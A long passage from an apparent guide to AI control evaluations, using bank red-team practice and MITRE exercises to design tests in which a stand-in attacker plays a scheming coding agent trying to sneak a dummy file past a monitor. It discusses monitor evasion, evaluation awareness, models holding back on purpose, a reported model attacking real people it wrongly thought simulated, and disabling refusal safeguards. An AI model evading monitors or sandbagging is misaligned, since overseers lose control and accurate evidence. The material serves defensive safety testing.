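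The testers may never get in, even in twelve weeks. The bank then learns that its outer defences are good but nothing about the inner ones. Organisers can avoid this with an assumed breach, in which the attacker starts inside, for instance with an ordinary employee's account. Norges Bank calls this an insider scenario and considers it no less valid than an attack from outside.

A test that assumes a breach estimates only the probability that an attacker who is already inside reaches the flag. The probability of a successful attack from outside is that figure multiplied by the probability of getting in. If an attacker gets in one time in ten and then reaches the flag four times in ten, the overall chance is 4%, but the test would give 40%. The higher figure is still useful as an upper limit, as long as the testers start from a position at least as good as the one a real attacker would have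 reached.

The company has given a coding agent an account, so *p*₁ is 1, and the evaluators only have to choose how much access the stand-in starts with. They can run two rounds. In the first, the stand-in has the agent's normal permissions and must find its own way to the repository that holds the dummy file. In the second, it can read that repository from the start, so the evaluators can test the monitor even if the access limits stopped every attempt in the first round.

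### Leg-ups

A red team that gets stuck can receive a leg-up, meaning information or access that lets it continue. Norges Bank sorts leg-ups by whether they make up for a lack of time, a lack of resources or an ethical limit. Unlike testers, who are bound by a deadline and a contract, real attackers can spend months preparing, buy whatever they lack and break the law.

Help from the organisers can make a test more realistic. For example, the testers might obtain a scrambled password that they cannot crack before the test ends, but that a real attacker with more computing power could. Norges Bank lets the organisers hand over the password only if they judge that somebody could feasibly crack it.

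Bait emails work in a similar way. If no employee falls for them, the organisers may have a member of the control team click on one, on the assumption that somebody would eventually have done so. Norges Bank allows this only if the earlier emails failed because staff did not respond, not because security software blocked them. Giving a leg-up after the software blocked the emails would hide the fact that a safeguard had worked.

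The ECB's general rule is that background information should be something an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time and without legal or moral constraints.

The ECB also allows leg-ups for a reason that has little to do with realism, which is to keep a test going when the bank has defended itself well enough to stop the testers. The bank then finds out how its next layer of defence performs, but the result holds only for an attacker who has somehow got past the previous layer.

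mnemonic's *Leg-ups in TIBER testing* describes a case near the border between the two uses. Testers from this security company first received information about the layout of a web server, which got them nowhere. They then asked the control team to install a program on the server through which they could give it commands. The company describes this request as about as far as it is willing to go. It defends the request on the grounds that comparable attackers had gained such access in earlier incidents. To anyone who calls this cheating, it replies that the test exists to teach the bank as much as possible. This is a good answer for a learning exercise, but it would not be enough in a safety case. A developer who wants to claim that harm is unlikely has to account for everything it gave away.

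The European rules make that accounting possible. The red team lists in its plan the leg-ups it may need, and the ECB wants it to specify who grants each one, by what deadline and through what procedure. The control team and the test manager must both approve any leg-up not in the plan. Norges Bank prefers leg-ups that give the testers information over those that give them access, because information helps them less. Every leg-up the red team uses goes into its report and the final summary.

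Two kinds of help are not allowed. The organisers may not switch off security controls, because the test would no longer reflect what the bank can do. They also may not give the testers a flag directly, although Norges Bank allows this for intermediate flags, such as a set of login details, if the testers still have work to do afterwards. By this standard, the company may let the stand-in read the repository with the dummy file, because reaching the flag means releasing the file, but it may not turn off the monitor.

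### What to tell the stand-in attacker

The ECB's rule for background information can be applied to AI by asking whether the real model could have found the information out, given more time. Some concessions easily pass this test. For example, in the slow scenario from the attacker description, the hostile agent does honest work for weeks and learns how its colleagues review code. If the evaluators don't want to wait that long, they can have an honest copy of the agent do the work and give the stand-in that copy's notes to make up for the missing time.

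Suppose staff check a few randomly chosen code changes each day, and the evaluators tell the stand-in which ones they will check tomorrow. No model could have worked that out, however long it waited. An attack that succeeds only because of this knowledge does not show that the safeguards would fail in use.

If a stand-in knows more than the real model could know and still fails, that is strong evidence for the safeguards. If it succeeds, the extra knowledge may have made the safeguards look weaker than they are, so the evaluators have to repeat the test without it. A stand-in that knows too little can make the safeguards look stronger than they are, so the test gives clear evidence only when the stand-in succeeds.

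**System design.** The stand-in should know the code, the tools, the repository layout and how changes get approved. The real agent learns most of this on the job, and a stand-in without it would spend the test learning it. The ECB has found that banks gain more from a test when they provide more of the relevant information. If the stand-in fails, the safeguards have held against an attacker that knew the system.

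**Safeguards in use.** It is harder to decide how much the attacker should know about the safeguards. The real agent might find the monitor's settings in a repository or have learned about the product from a published description in its training data. The monitor may even run on the same underlying model as the agent, in which case the agent probably has some idea of how it judges. The ECB objects to internal testers because they know what the bank can detect, but that objection is much weaker here because the real attacker is an insider.

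However, the company may store the monitor's exact instructions where the agent cannot read them, so the evaluators can give the stand-in a general description in the main test and the full details in a harsher one. The company does not have to rely on keeping the details secret if the stand-in fails even with them. If the stand-in succeeds only with the full details, the company must show that the agent cannot obtain them.

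Logs of past alerts show what the monitor tends to notice. The stand-in should get these logs if the agent could have read them, which the company can check by looking up the agent's permissions. Otherwise, the stand-in should get only what the agent sees in normal work, such as the comments on a rejected change. If an attack succeeds but required logs the agent can't open, the company should keep those logs restricted, but the result does not by itself mean that the agent could defeat the monitor.

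**The exact test cases.** A red team that sees the tasks in advance can prepare its best attack for each one, which gives the evaluators a severe test quickly. But a working agent sees each task only when it arrives, so it can prepare only for the kinds of task that recur. Giving the stand-in old tasks from the same repositories lets it prepare in the same way. If the stand-in succeeds after seeing the exact cases, it may have tailored its attack to them, and the evaluators should try again with new ones. If it fails despite having seen them, the result is especially reassuring for the company.

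The evaluators could tell the stand-in after each attempt whether the monitor flagged it. This makes up for the stand-in's lack of practice, since a model that runs in many copies over many months might get a good deal of practice. However, a real agent would not see an alert that goes silently to staff, and it could lose its access after one detected attempt. Unlimited feedback with no penalty removes the danger of getting caught, while extra time would not. If the stand-in succeeds after such rehearsals, this shows that the safeguards have a weakness, but not that a model could find it before somebody stopped it. In the final test, the stand-in should see only the responses that the real agent would see.

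The evaluators should record each of these concessions and the reason for it, as a bank's control team does when it gives the red team a leg-up. Readers of the safety case can then see which parts of the result depend on the concessions.

### When the model suspects a test

In a bank test, the organisers worry about whether the defenders know it is a test, but the attackers can know. When researchers watch an unmodified model to see whether it misbehaves, the model is the possible attacker, and it must not know it is being tested. Evaluation awareness therefore makes the system look safer than it is, just as warning the blue team does.

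A model that considers that it might be in a test may still act as it normally would, but its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it would act if it were sure it wasn't being tested.

A model can also misbehave while it believes its surroundings are artificial. In a July 2026 cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who were not involved in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulated copies of the test. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

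They found similar results in models from other companies. The mistaken belief therefore does not fully excuse bad behaviour, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. For an evaluator watching an unprompted model, good behaviour is much weaker evidence than bad behaviour.

A stand-in instructed to attack avoids much of this difficulty. The evaluators already assume a harmful aim, so they do not need to catch the model revealing one. Even if the stand-in is told that it is in a test, as a bank's testers are, its attacks can still show what the safeguards would stop.

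Part of the problem remains. If the stand-in is the company's own model and really does have hidden aims, it may hold back when told to attack, because a weak attack would lead to looser safeguards. This is a large part of what makes elicitation hard.

A stand-in that knows it is in a test also loses nothing by getting caught. It may make reckless attempts that a scheming model would avoid and get caught more often, which would make the safeguards look better than they are. Evaluators can reduce this error by ending the stand-in's run as soon as staff confirm what it is doing, so that it loses any further chance to attack.

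The defenders can also suspect a test. If the monitor is a capable AI model, the Commission's concern about alert staff applies to it. An implausible task or an oddly named account might make it more suspicious, or lead it to dismiss the episode as an exercise, as with the conspicuous accounts in Norges Bank's guidance. The evaluators should therefore set up the stand-in's account in the ordinary way and place its tasks among real ones.

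### The knowledge table for the coding agent

The company's evaluators can now fill in the entries they left open. Both they and the outside person who can throw out the result know everything in the table.

| Item | Stand-in attacker | Monitor and alert staff | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a test is under way | Knows | Do not know during the final test | Defenders who expect a test are more alert. |
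| The flag | Knows the dummy file's name and that its release counts as success | Do not know that the file is a dummy | Guessing the target is not part of the test. |
| Starting access | Round one: the agent's normal permissions. Round two: it can also read the repository with the file. | See an ordinary agent account | Round two tests the monitor even if the access limits hold. |
| System design | Knows the code, the tools and the approval process | Know what they need for their normal work | The real agent learns this on the job. |
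| Safeguards in use | Main test: a general description. Harsher test: full details. | Know their own procedures | The comparison shows whether the company relies on secrecy. |
| Past logs | Has whatever the agent's permissions allow it to read | Have their usual access | The company can check the permissions. |
| Test tasks | Has old tasks of the same kind, and sees each new one when it arrives | See the new tasks mixed with real work | No model could know the exact tasks in advance. |
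| Feedback on detection | In the final test, sees only the blocks and comments that the real agent would see | See their own alerts | Silent alerts stay silent in real use. |
| Which actions belong to the test | Knows its own | Do not know | The evaluators use this record to recognise real misbehaviour by the agent. |

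## Making the stand-in attacker strong enough

A stand-in with the right goal, starting position and information can still be bad at attacking. If it is, the safeguards will look good whatever their quality.

Suppose the stand-in makes 50 independent attempts and the dummy file never leaves the company. If the stand-in always succeeds without safeguards, then the safeguards have stopped 50 competent attacks, and the evaluators can be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of such attacks would get through. If it succeeds only one time in ten without safeguards, about 45 of the 50 attempts would have failed anyway, so the safeguards faced only about five competent attacks. Stopping all five is compatible with safeguards that let 45% of competent attacks through. The company's records would contain 50 failures in either case, so the evaluators have to establish the stand-in's strength separately.

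### How security teams check their attackers

The European Commission sets minimum qualifications for the people who test European banks. An outside red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience in penetration and red-team testing, and at least two other testers with two years each. Its members must have taken part in at least five such assignments between them, and the testers must supply five references. The team also needs to know the bank's business and have a wide range of skills, such as writing attack software, deceiving staff and getting into buildings. Banks should not hire people who have only done conventional penetration tests.

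In exceptional circumstances, a bank may hire testers who do not meet the requirements, as long as it takes steps to reduce the resulting risk and documents those steps.

These rules are based on a team's past experience. That works tolerably well for people, since someone who has led red teams for five years is unlikely to be very bad at it. A model's closest equivalent to a track record is its benchmark scores, which depend heavily on how the benchmark was run.

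Strom and colleagues describe a more direct check, in which the white team determines while planning an exercise whether the red team can carry out the adversary behaviour well enough to test the defence. If it can't, the two teams close the gap, which may mean building or buying tools and trying them out. Unlike a leg-up, this help comes before the test.

MITRE's check covers one behaviour at a time. A team with excellent references for breaking into web servers may never have spent a month quietly reading somebody's email, and those references are not much help if the scenario requires it. AI evaluators need to check whether the stand-in attacker can sustain the kind of operation the scenario requires, because a model can be very good at writing code and still lose track of a plan after a few hours.

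### Scripts, planners, people and models

The simplest attacker is a script that carries out one technique. Atomic Red Team is a free library of such scripts. According to Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues, it covers 14 of the 15 tactics in ATT&CK, but it has no planning component, so a person has to decide what to run and when.

Caldera, a free platform from MITRE, plans attacks automatically. It has a library of more than 1,700 attack actions, and a central server instructs programs on the target computers which action to run next. Users assign high rewards to the actions they care about, such as sending out sensitive files, and the planner gathers the information those actions require. Tests start with the attacker already inside, and repeating a test generally produces the same sequence of actions.

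The other two candidates are human experts and language-model agents.

| Attacker | Cost | Repeatability | Adaptability | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-technique scripts | Very low | Exact | None | Many techniques, but no campaigns |
| Automated planners | Low once somebody has set them up | Exact, if the user wants it | Can switch to another action in the library | Limited to the library |
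| Human experts | High: in a European bank test, at least three specialists for twelve weeks | Poor | High | High, but few attempts |
| Language-model agents | Tens to hundreds of dollars for a long attack | Many runs of the same model, though no two are identical | High in the newest models | High, although copies of one model tend to share preferences |

Zilberman, Puzis and colleagues (2020) reviewed 11 free emulation tools in *SoK*. They found that human red teams are expensive to use repeatedly and cannot repeat a test exactly. Tools fix both problems and let people with less expertise run a test, but Zilberman and colleagues do not think the tools can replace human hackers.

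The company with the coding agent could use scripts to check that its logging and monitoring are connected. If a script opens the dummy file and the monitor receives no record of it, the evaluators have found a fault in a few minutes without running an expensive test. For the safety case, the company still needs an attacker that can change its plans.

### How Bounty Hunter chooses its next action

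Automated planners can adapt to some extent. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues built Bounty Hunter, an add-on for Caldera, to find its own way to a goal, imitate different kinds of attackers and vary its route between tests.

1. It keeps a list of what it knows about the target, such as the location of a folder.
2. Each action in its library has preconditions, meaning facts that it must already know, and postconditions, meaning facts that it will learn if the action succeeds. When one action supplies a fact that another needs, Bounty Hunter links the two.
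3. The user names a goal action. By default this gets a reward of 1,000, and every other action gets 1.
4. Bounty Hunter calculates a "future reward" for each action, which counts the action's own reward and the rewards it leads to, with a discount for each step of delay.
5. Of the actions whose preconditions it has met, it runs the one with the highest future reward. It adds what it has learned to its list and chooses again. If the action fails, it looks for another route.

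In symbols, the future reward of an action *a* that lies *d* steps ahead is

*f*(*a*, *d*) = *r*ₐ × *g*ᵈ + max *f*(*b*, *d* + 1),

where *r*ₐ is the action's own reward, *g* is the discount factor (0.4 by default) and the maximum runs over the actions *b* that *a* makes possible. Say the goal is to send out a sensitive folder, which first requires compressing it and, before that, finding it. Sending is worth 1,000. Compressing is worth 1 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 401. Finding is worth 1 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.16 × 1,000, or about 161. At the start only finding is possible, so Bounty Hunter does that, and the rewards then lead it to the other two.

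The user can also make the attacker quieter or noisier. Each action has a detectability value, based on how many log entries and alerts it produced in a trial. Bounty Hunter multiplies the future reward by this value raised to a power that the user chooses. In one experiment, it could collect the same information in a noisy way, with a detectability value of 2, or a quieter way, with a value of 1.27. With the power set to 1, the noisy way scored 802 and the quieter one 509, so Bounty Hunter chose the noisy way. With the power set to −1, the noisy way scored 200.5 and the quieter one about 316, so it chose the quieter way.

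To vary its attacks, Bounty Hunter can choose actions at random, with odds proportional to their future rewards. If the user fixes the random seed, it makes the same choices again. An organiser can therefore surprise the defenders in one exercise and repeat the same attack in the next.

Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues tested Bounty Hunter on a network of three Windows computers, using actions from one of MITRE's APT29 scenarios. Starting with only a range of network addresses, it reached its goal in about 12.5 minutes and recovered when a search for login details found nothing. When they let it choose actions at random and ran the test 1,000 times, it produced 999 different sequences with an average of 15.58 actions. When they raised the reward for the goal to 10,000, it explored less and produced 628 different sequences with an average of 5.16 actions.

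These figures measure the variety of the sequences, not their strength. All 999 reached the goal through the same four main actions, one of which had two versions. They differed in the order of the steps and in the number of irrelevant actions between them. A defence that reliably blocked an action that every sequence needed would have stopped them all.

The network was also deliberately weak, with its antivirus software switched off. Bounty Hunter needs the software to be off, or an exception in its settings, because common antivirus products recognise Caldera's standard programs. Zilberman and colleagues point out that a tool with this requirement is unsuitable for testing antivirus protection.

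The planner would make a poor hostile coding agent for another reason. With the default discount, a goal five steps away keeps only about 1% of its value, so Bounty Hunter always favors goals it can reach soon. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues note that it may compress and send a folder containing a single file instead of collecting more files first. It would not do weeks of honest work while waiting for a good moment to attack unless the user set the rewards to favor waiting.

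### Getting the best out of a model

A language-model agent can wait, improvise and write its own tools, but whether it does so in a test depends a good deal on the people running it. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which describes how its researchers draw out a model's abilities, a process called elicitation. The protocol cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. A new model may therefore look no better than an older one in tests if its abilities are elicited less carefully.

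A prompt can tell the model to plan ahead and divide the task into parts. Evaluators should try several prompts on practice tasks, since wording that suits one model may confuse another.

Models do better with tools such as a command line or a programming environment, and with a scaffold, the software that feeds results back to the model and keeps it working over many steps. The stand-in attacker needs at least the real coding agent's scaffold, and a better one if the agent could have built it from what it can access.

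The evaluators can train a copy of the model further, either on examples of the task or by rewarding it for success. This takes more resources than rewriting a prompt, but it can bring out abilities that no prompt does.

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Counting the best of 20 is fair when testing the stand-in attacker's raw ability, but not in the final test, where a run ends once staff confirm what the stand-in is doing. The evaluators can let the stand-in compare many plans before it acts, but should count everything it does in the monitored repository.

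Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that a model can read and write. In 2026, AISI found that raising these caps changed the measured abilities of AI agents, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve, and how fast the best models appeared to be improving. A cap chosen to save money can therefore make the attacker look weaker than it is.

Under AISI's protocol, researchers start from a baseline, run a pilot study, and report both what worked and what did not. They also look for gross failures and fix them. If the stand-in keeps failing because it misreads a tool's error message, the evaluators should fix the tool and rerun the test. If it fails because it cannot follow the code, and better prompts and training make no difference, they have probably reached a real limit of its ability.

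Elicitation takes time, and evaluators who leave it until the end may run out. NAAIMES (2026) offers outside evaluators guidance from an international network of AI evaluation bodies. The guidance follows the order in which evaluators should work, and it places elicitation experiments next to the design of the test protocol.

AISI also uses elicitation to represent malicious users with different levels of skill, some of whom would not know how to get much out of a model. A control evaluation should instead use the best elicitation the evaluators can manage, even if an ordinary user could never match it, because a scheming model would apply whatever abilities it has to its own aim, regardless of a user's skill at writing prompts.

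### When a model won't attack

A model may fail because it is unable or because it is unwilling, and the two can look the same in a table of results.

Refusal is the most visible form of unwillingness. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to elicit prohibited help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is a much stronger attacker than Sol when refusals are removed, but an evaluator who tested both models with their safeguards on might conclude that it was the weaker one.

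The usual remedy is to test a version of the model with its safeguards against this kind of request turned off. Normally only the model's developer can supply one. If the developer won't, the company can train a freely downloadable model to act as the attacker, though that attacker will be somewhat weaker.

Holding back is harder to deal with, because a model that does it on purpose will seem to be trying. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues studied this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) by training models to perform at their full ability when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They knew what each model could do, so they could measure how much of that ability an evaluator without the password would recover.

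Further training on a few good demonstrations of the task was often enough to restore the hidden ability completely. Training on one task could also restore abilities locked on other tasks, even behind other passwords. When the researchers had no demonstrations but could score the answers, they could still often recover the ability by rewarding high-scoring answers. Further training was less dependable without good demonstrations, and nobody may be able to write them for a model that surpasses every available expert.

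These results favour training the stand-in over only instructing it. Training suits the coding-agent test because the evaluators can always score whether the dummy file got out. But the password-locked models had learned a fixed habit of underperforming and had no plan to resist retraining, while a scheming model might have one. The experiments show that training removes one kind of concealment, but they didn't test it on a model that actively resisted.

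The company should also run the trained copy only in a closed test environment, because it has taken a model it merely suspected of being dangerous and trained it to attack.

### How quickly an attacker's strength dates

Even good elicitation draws out only what a particular model can do. At the end of 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* showed how much capabilities can change from one model to the next.

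Zero Energy is a simulated company network with a research division, and the attacker's goal is to take control of that division's Windows computers. It has stronger security than AISI's earlier network, The Last Ones, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to get through The Last Ones, in April 2026. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

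The median times below come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), and the run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

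An infrastructure fault cut short one more run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

If Zero Energy had been a real company's network, and the company had tested it with GPT-5.6 Sol as the stand-in attacker, it would have recorded no successful attacks, even though either Astra model could have compromised the network every time.

The result is a limited measure of attacking strength. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is the right choice for a stand-in but does not reflect what the public can use. The network's computers had automated protection, but no people or AI systems responded to alerts, so the models faced no consequences for triggering them. Help Net Security also notes that some Windows protections were disabled and that the network lacked the cloud services and real users most companies have.

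A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login details. They had in effect started from an assumed breach, and AISI plans to test starts both inside and outside the network in the next version. The error matters less for the coding agent, because an agent with an account is already inside. The lack of defenders is a bigger problem, because a model that can take over an unwatched network may still be clumsy when somebody is watching, and a control evaluation has to test this separately.

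Attackers could be even stronger than these results indicate. Engadget reports that AISI regards the results as a lower bound on what the models can do. Better scaffolds, larger budgets or a person guiding the agent could improve them.

The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens. When AISI earlier estimated how fast models were improving, using a different set of narrower tasks, it capped runs at 2.5 million tokens. Under that cap, the typical successful run on Zero Energy would have stopped about 3% of the way through.

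### Using people or an older model instead

If the company does not have access to the strongest model, or wants to prepare for one that does not exist yet, it has to decide whether something weaker can stand in for that model.

If an older model gets the dummy file out under the agreed rules, the company should fix the safeguards before it spends money on a better attacker. If the older model fails, the evaluators have to show that the newer model is only slightly better at the relevant tasks.

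The gap is hard to guess from general scores. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". Because the improvement ranged from more than fourfold to none, an evaluator cannot test with the old model and multiply the result by a standard factor.

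Freely downloadable models are attractive stand-ins because the company can train them however it likes. AISI found in 2026 that they lag the leading closed models by four to seven months in cyber ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. How much that lag matters depends on how fast the leading models are improving. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber task a leading model could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a downloadable model four to seven months behind can handle tasks about a third to a half as long as a leading model can. Newer models have since exceeded that trend.

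Human experts used to be the safer choice. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) describes a contest that the training company Hack The Box held in April 2025. AI teams solved 19 of the 20 easy challenges and performed about as well on them as 403 human teams, but the humans were far ahead on the final, multi-step challenges. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues likewise judged that the language-model tools they reviewed struggled to plan long attacks. But Zero Energy required long plans, and the newest models managed them without help, so evaluators can no longer assume that a human team is stronger than the model it represents.

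Evaluators can check whether a human red team is strong enough to stand in for the model by giving both the same practice tasks. If the people do clearly better on tasks that resemble the attack, they can represent the model for now, at least in skill. They will still be a poor substitute where the model's advantage comes from stamina or numbers.

People are most useful when they work with a model. They can notice that it keeps repeating one kind of attack and suggest another. If the team succeeds with an attack the model has never tried, the evaluators can give the model the team's plan and see whether it can carry the plan out. If it can, the company has to assume its own agent could attack the same way, because the agent might someday think of the plan itself.

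### The strength check for the coding agent

Before the final test, the company's evaluators run a check in two parts.

In the first part, the evaluators put a dummy file in a sealed copy of the repositories and tools, with the monitor and the blocks switched off. A staff member removes the file first to prove that it can be done. The stand-in then tries 20 times and must succeed at least 18 times.

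With no safeguards, removing a file may take a single command, and passing such an easy task would show little about the stand-in's ability. The task should therefore require the abilities listed in the attacker description. The stand-in has to find the repository that holds the file, complete several ordinary coding jobs to an acceptable standard along the way, and resume its plan after a break with only its own notes.

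If the stand-in attacker fails, the evaluators read the records to find out why. They can repair a broken tool, and they can train or replace a model that refuses. The coding agent's own model may also lack the skill, even after thorough elicitation. That would be good news for the company, because it would be evidence that this agent could not do the harm even if it tried. But the evaluators would still need a more capable attacker to learn whether the safeguards work.

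In the second part, which looks at effort, the evaluators run the stand-in against the safeguards in rehearsal and double its token budget several times. Suppose it gets the file out in 5% of attempts with 5 million tokens per attempt, 15% with 10 million, 30% with 20 million, 34% with 40 million and 35% with 80 million. The success rate has levelled off, so a final test with 40 million tokens per attempt would come close to the most this stand-in can do. If the rate had still been climbing at 80 million, the evaluators could report only a minimum success rate.

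A few attempts at each budget will not show this. If the true rate is 35%, the result of 20 attempts will typically be off by about 11 percentage points, which is enough to make a rising rate look flat. With 200 attempts, the typical error is about 3 points. At the median price of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, 200 attempts would cost $33,600, so the company may prefer to run many attempts at the two largest budgets and few at the others.

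The curve can also stay at zero, either because the safeguards are excellent or because the stand-in never gets close. In that case, the evaluators can plot how far the stand-in gets instead of whether it succeeds. AISI did this for The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview finished only 3 of its 10 attempts but completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. A stand-in that gets further each time its budget doubles has not reached its limit, even if it has never completed the attack.

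Neither part can replace the further training. A password-locked model that isn't given its password would produce a flat curve at the level of the weak model it was imitating. The evaluators should therefore draw the curve again after training the stand-in, and use the higher of the two curves.

The result of the check will also go out of date. Help Net Security reports that after Zero Energy, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. The company should record the stand-in's model, scaffold and budget with the result, and repeat the check whenever it gives the coding agent a new model or better tools.

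## Running open exercises and unannounced tests

Once the stand-in is strong enough, the company has to decide how much to tell the people who build and run the safeguards about each attack. In an open exercise, the red team shows the defenders each attack. In an unannounced test, the defenders have to notice it themselves. MITRE's cyber games were in between, because the defenders knew that an attack had taken place but not when, where or how.

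### MITRE's cyber games

MITRE held six games in 2012 and 2013 on about 250 computers in its corporate network that employees were using for their ordinary work. A detection rule that works in a laboratory may be useless in an office, where staff and administrators constantly do things that look like an attack.

Strom and colleagues describe the games as a cycle of seven steps:

1. The researchers choose which attacker behaviours they want to detect.
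2. They check that the computers record the necessary data, and add sensors if they don't.
3. They write detection rules and make sure that ordinary work does not set them off too often.
4. The white team writes a scenario that includes the chosen behaviours.
5. The red team carries it out, starting with access to one computer.
6. The blue team tries to reconstruct what the red team did.
7. The three teams compare the reconstruction with the real attack and decide what to work on in the next cycle.

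The researchers tested their rules every few months and worked on only a few rules at a time, so they soon learned which ideas to keep.

The blue team usually began its investigation several weeks after the attack, and the organisers told it only that the attack fell within a period of about a month. It started with the rules it trusted most, which suggested a computer and a time to examine. It then applied less reliable rules to that computer and built a timeline. Gaps in the timeline gave it further leads. For instance, if a new program had run on a machine and nothing explained how it got there, the team looked for the missing step.

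MITRE separated the attack from the investigation partly to find several ways of detecting the same intruder. If the defenders had stopped the red team at the first alarm, there would have been no later steps to detect. Investigating afterwards was also realistic, since many organisations learn of a break-in only after it has happened. The defenders were researchers with other work to do, so they could not watch the network all the time, and telling them the dates would have given them a warning that real intruders don't give.

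The people who wrote the detection rules still checked them every few days in case of a real intrusion. If they found something suspicious, they asked the head of the white team whether it was part of the exercise. Once the rules had improved, they usually noticed the red team's attack while it was under way. Anyone who noticed it stayed out of the investigation until the others had narrowed the attack to a specific period, to avoid giving away the answer.

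Strom and colleagues acknowledge that in live exercises, defenders practise reacting in time to prevent damage, and each side pushes the other to improve. The company with the coding agent needs both live tests and delayed investigations. A delayed investigation can show whether its logs contain enough to reconstruct what the agent did, but only a live test will show whether the monitor and the staff can keep the file from leaving.

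### How the first three games went

In the first game, nobody on the blue team had a background in this kind of defence, while everyone on the red team had several years' experience. The red team deliberately made plenty of noise. It left marker files on the computers it reached as proof that it had been there, and the organisers could count these. MITRE had put its new sensors on only some machines, so the blue team could not follow the attack everywhere, but it still found a large part of it.

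For the second game, the red team renamed the Windows commands it used and stopped leaving files with names like "flag.txt". Many of the rules the researchers wrote after the first game found nothing, and the blue team had its worst result of the six games.

The researchers had also revised a rule from the first game that looked for commands intruders often run, drawn from more than 20 ATT&CK techniques. It had raised too many alarms, so they changed it to look for groups of these commands and added some it had missed. But it still relied on the commands' names. When the red team changed those, the blue team searched instead for the arguments, the extra instructions a user types after a command. This search produced more false alarms but found the red team, and the researchers later developed it into a full rule.

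Renaming and gaps in what the blue team could see both contributed to the poor result. The gaps arose because MITRE was still installing sensors during the game, and they make it impossible to tell how much of the drop came from the new tactics. In later games, the white team took more care to stabilize the network before the attack began.

The first game had been too easy and the second too hard, so in the third the white team had the red team use some techniques that the existing rules should catch and others that the blue team did not know. The blue team did about as well as in the first game. It identified most of the activity but had trouble working out what information the red team had taken and how it had kept its access. MITRE used the same mixture in the remaining games.

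The company should use the same mixture of familiar and unfamiliar attacks in its open rounds. Familiar attacks show whether a change to the monitor has broken anything, and unfamiliar ones show whether the monitor can handle more than the last attack. After the first game, MITRE's researchers had good reason to think they had fixed the weaknesses they knew about, but a fairly small variation undid much of that work. The people who build the monitor could easily make the same mistake if they study ten successful attacks and teach it to recognise only those ten.

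The blue team's members also barely coordinated at first and kept poor notes, so they struggled to explain their findings to each other or write them up. They later kept one shared timeline and a list of suspicious computers with the reasons for including each, and used a standard form to record each search.

### A purple-team session

In a purple-team session, nobody has to search through a month of records. SCYTHE's *Purple Team Exercise Framework v2 (PTEFv2)* (2021) sets out how to run one. SCYTHE sells software for emulating attacks and promotes it in the document, but teams can follow the method with other tools. A coordinator leads the group through one technique at a time:

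1. The coordinator or an intelligence analyst presents the attacker and the technique.
2. The defenders say what they expect to see, such as a log entry or an alert.
3. The red team carries out the technique with its screen visible to everyone, and gives the exact time, the source and the target.
4. The blue team follows its normal procedure to look for evidence and shows the others what it finds. The coordinator records the result.
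5. If a quick adjustment would make the technique easier to see, the defenders make it and the red team repeats the attack.
6. The group moves on to the next technique.

Because the defenders make a prediction before the attack, they can discover that they were wrong about their own systems. An analyst who expects an alert and doesn't get one has found a gap that nobody knew about. In *Building an Internal Red Team?*, Orchilles and Piazza advise discussing these expectations before the day of the exercise and including people from different management lines, since managers and technical staff may expect different things.

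The coordinator can record whether the computer logged the event, whether the log reached the central system, and whether it caused an alert. For more experienced teams, SCYTHE adds the time they take to detect, investigate and fix the problem. SCYTHE has since issued a fourth version of its *Purple Team Exercise Framework*, which replaces pass or fail with a score from 0 (no visibility) to 5 (an automated and well-tuned response). This version also covers AI, but as a target, so it offers little help when the AI system is the attacker.

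For the coding agent, the first test in a session might be for the stand-in to open a file in a repository unrelated to its task. The monitor's builders predict an alert. The stand-in opens the file in a test copy of the repositories, and no alert appears. The group finds that the monitor received the file's name but not the task text, so it could not detect that the two were unrelated. The builders add the task text, and the stand-in tries again. They also run some honest tasks that need files from other repositories, because a monitor that flags all of them would be useless.

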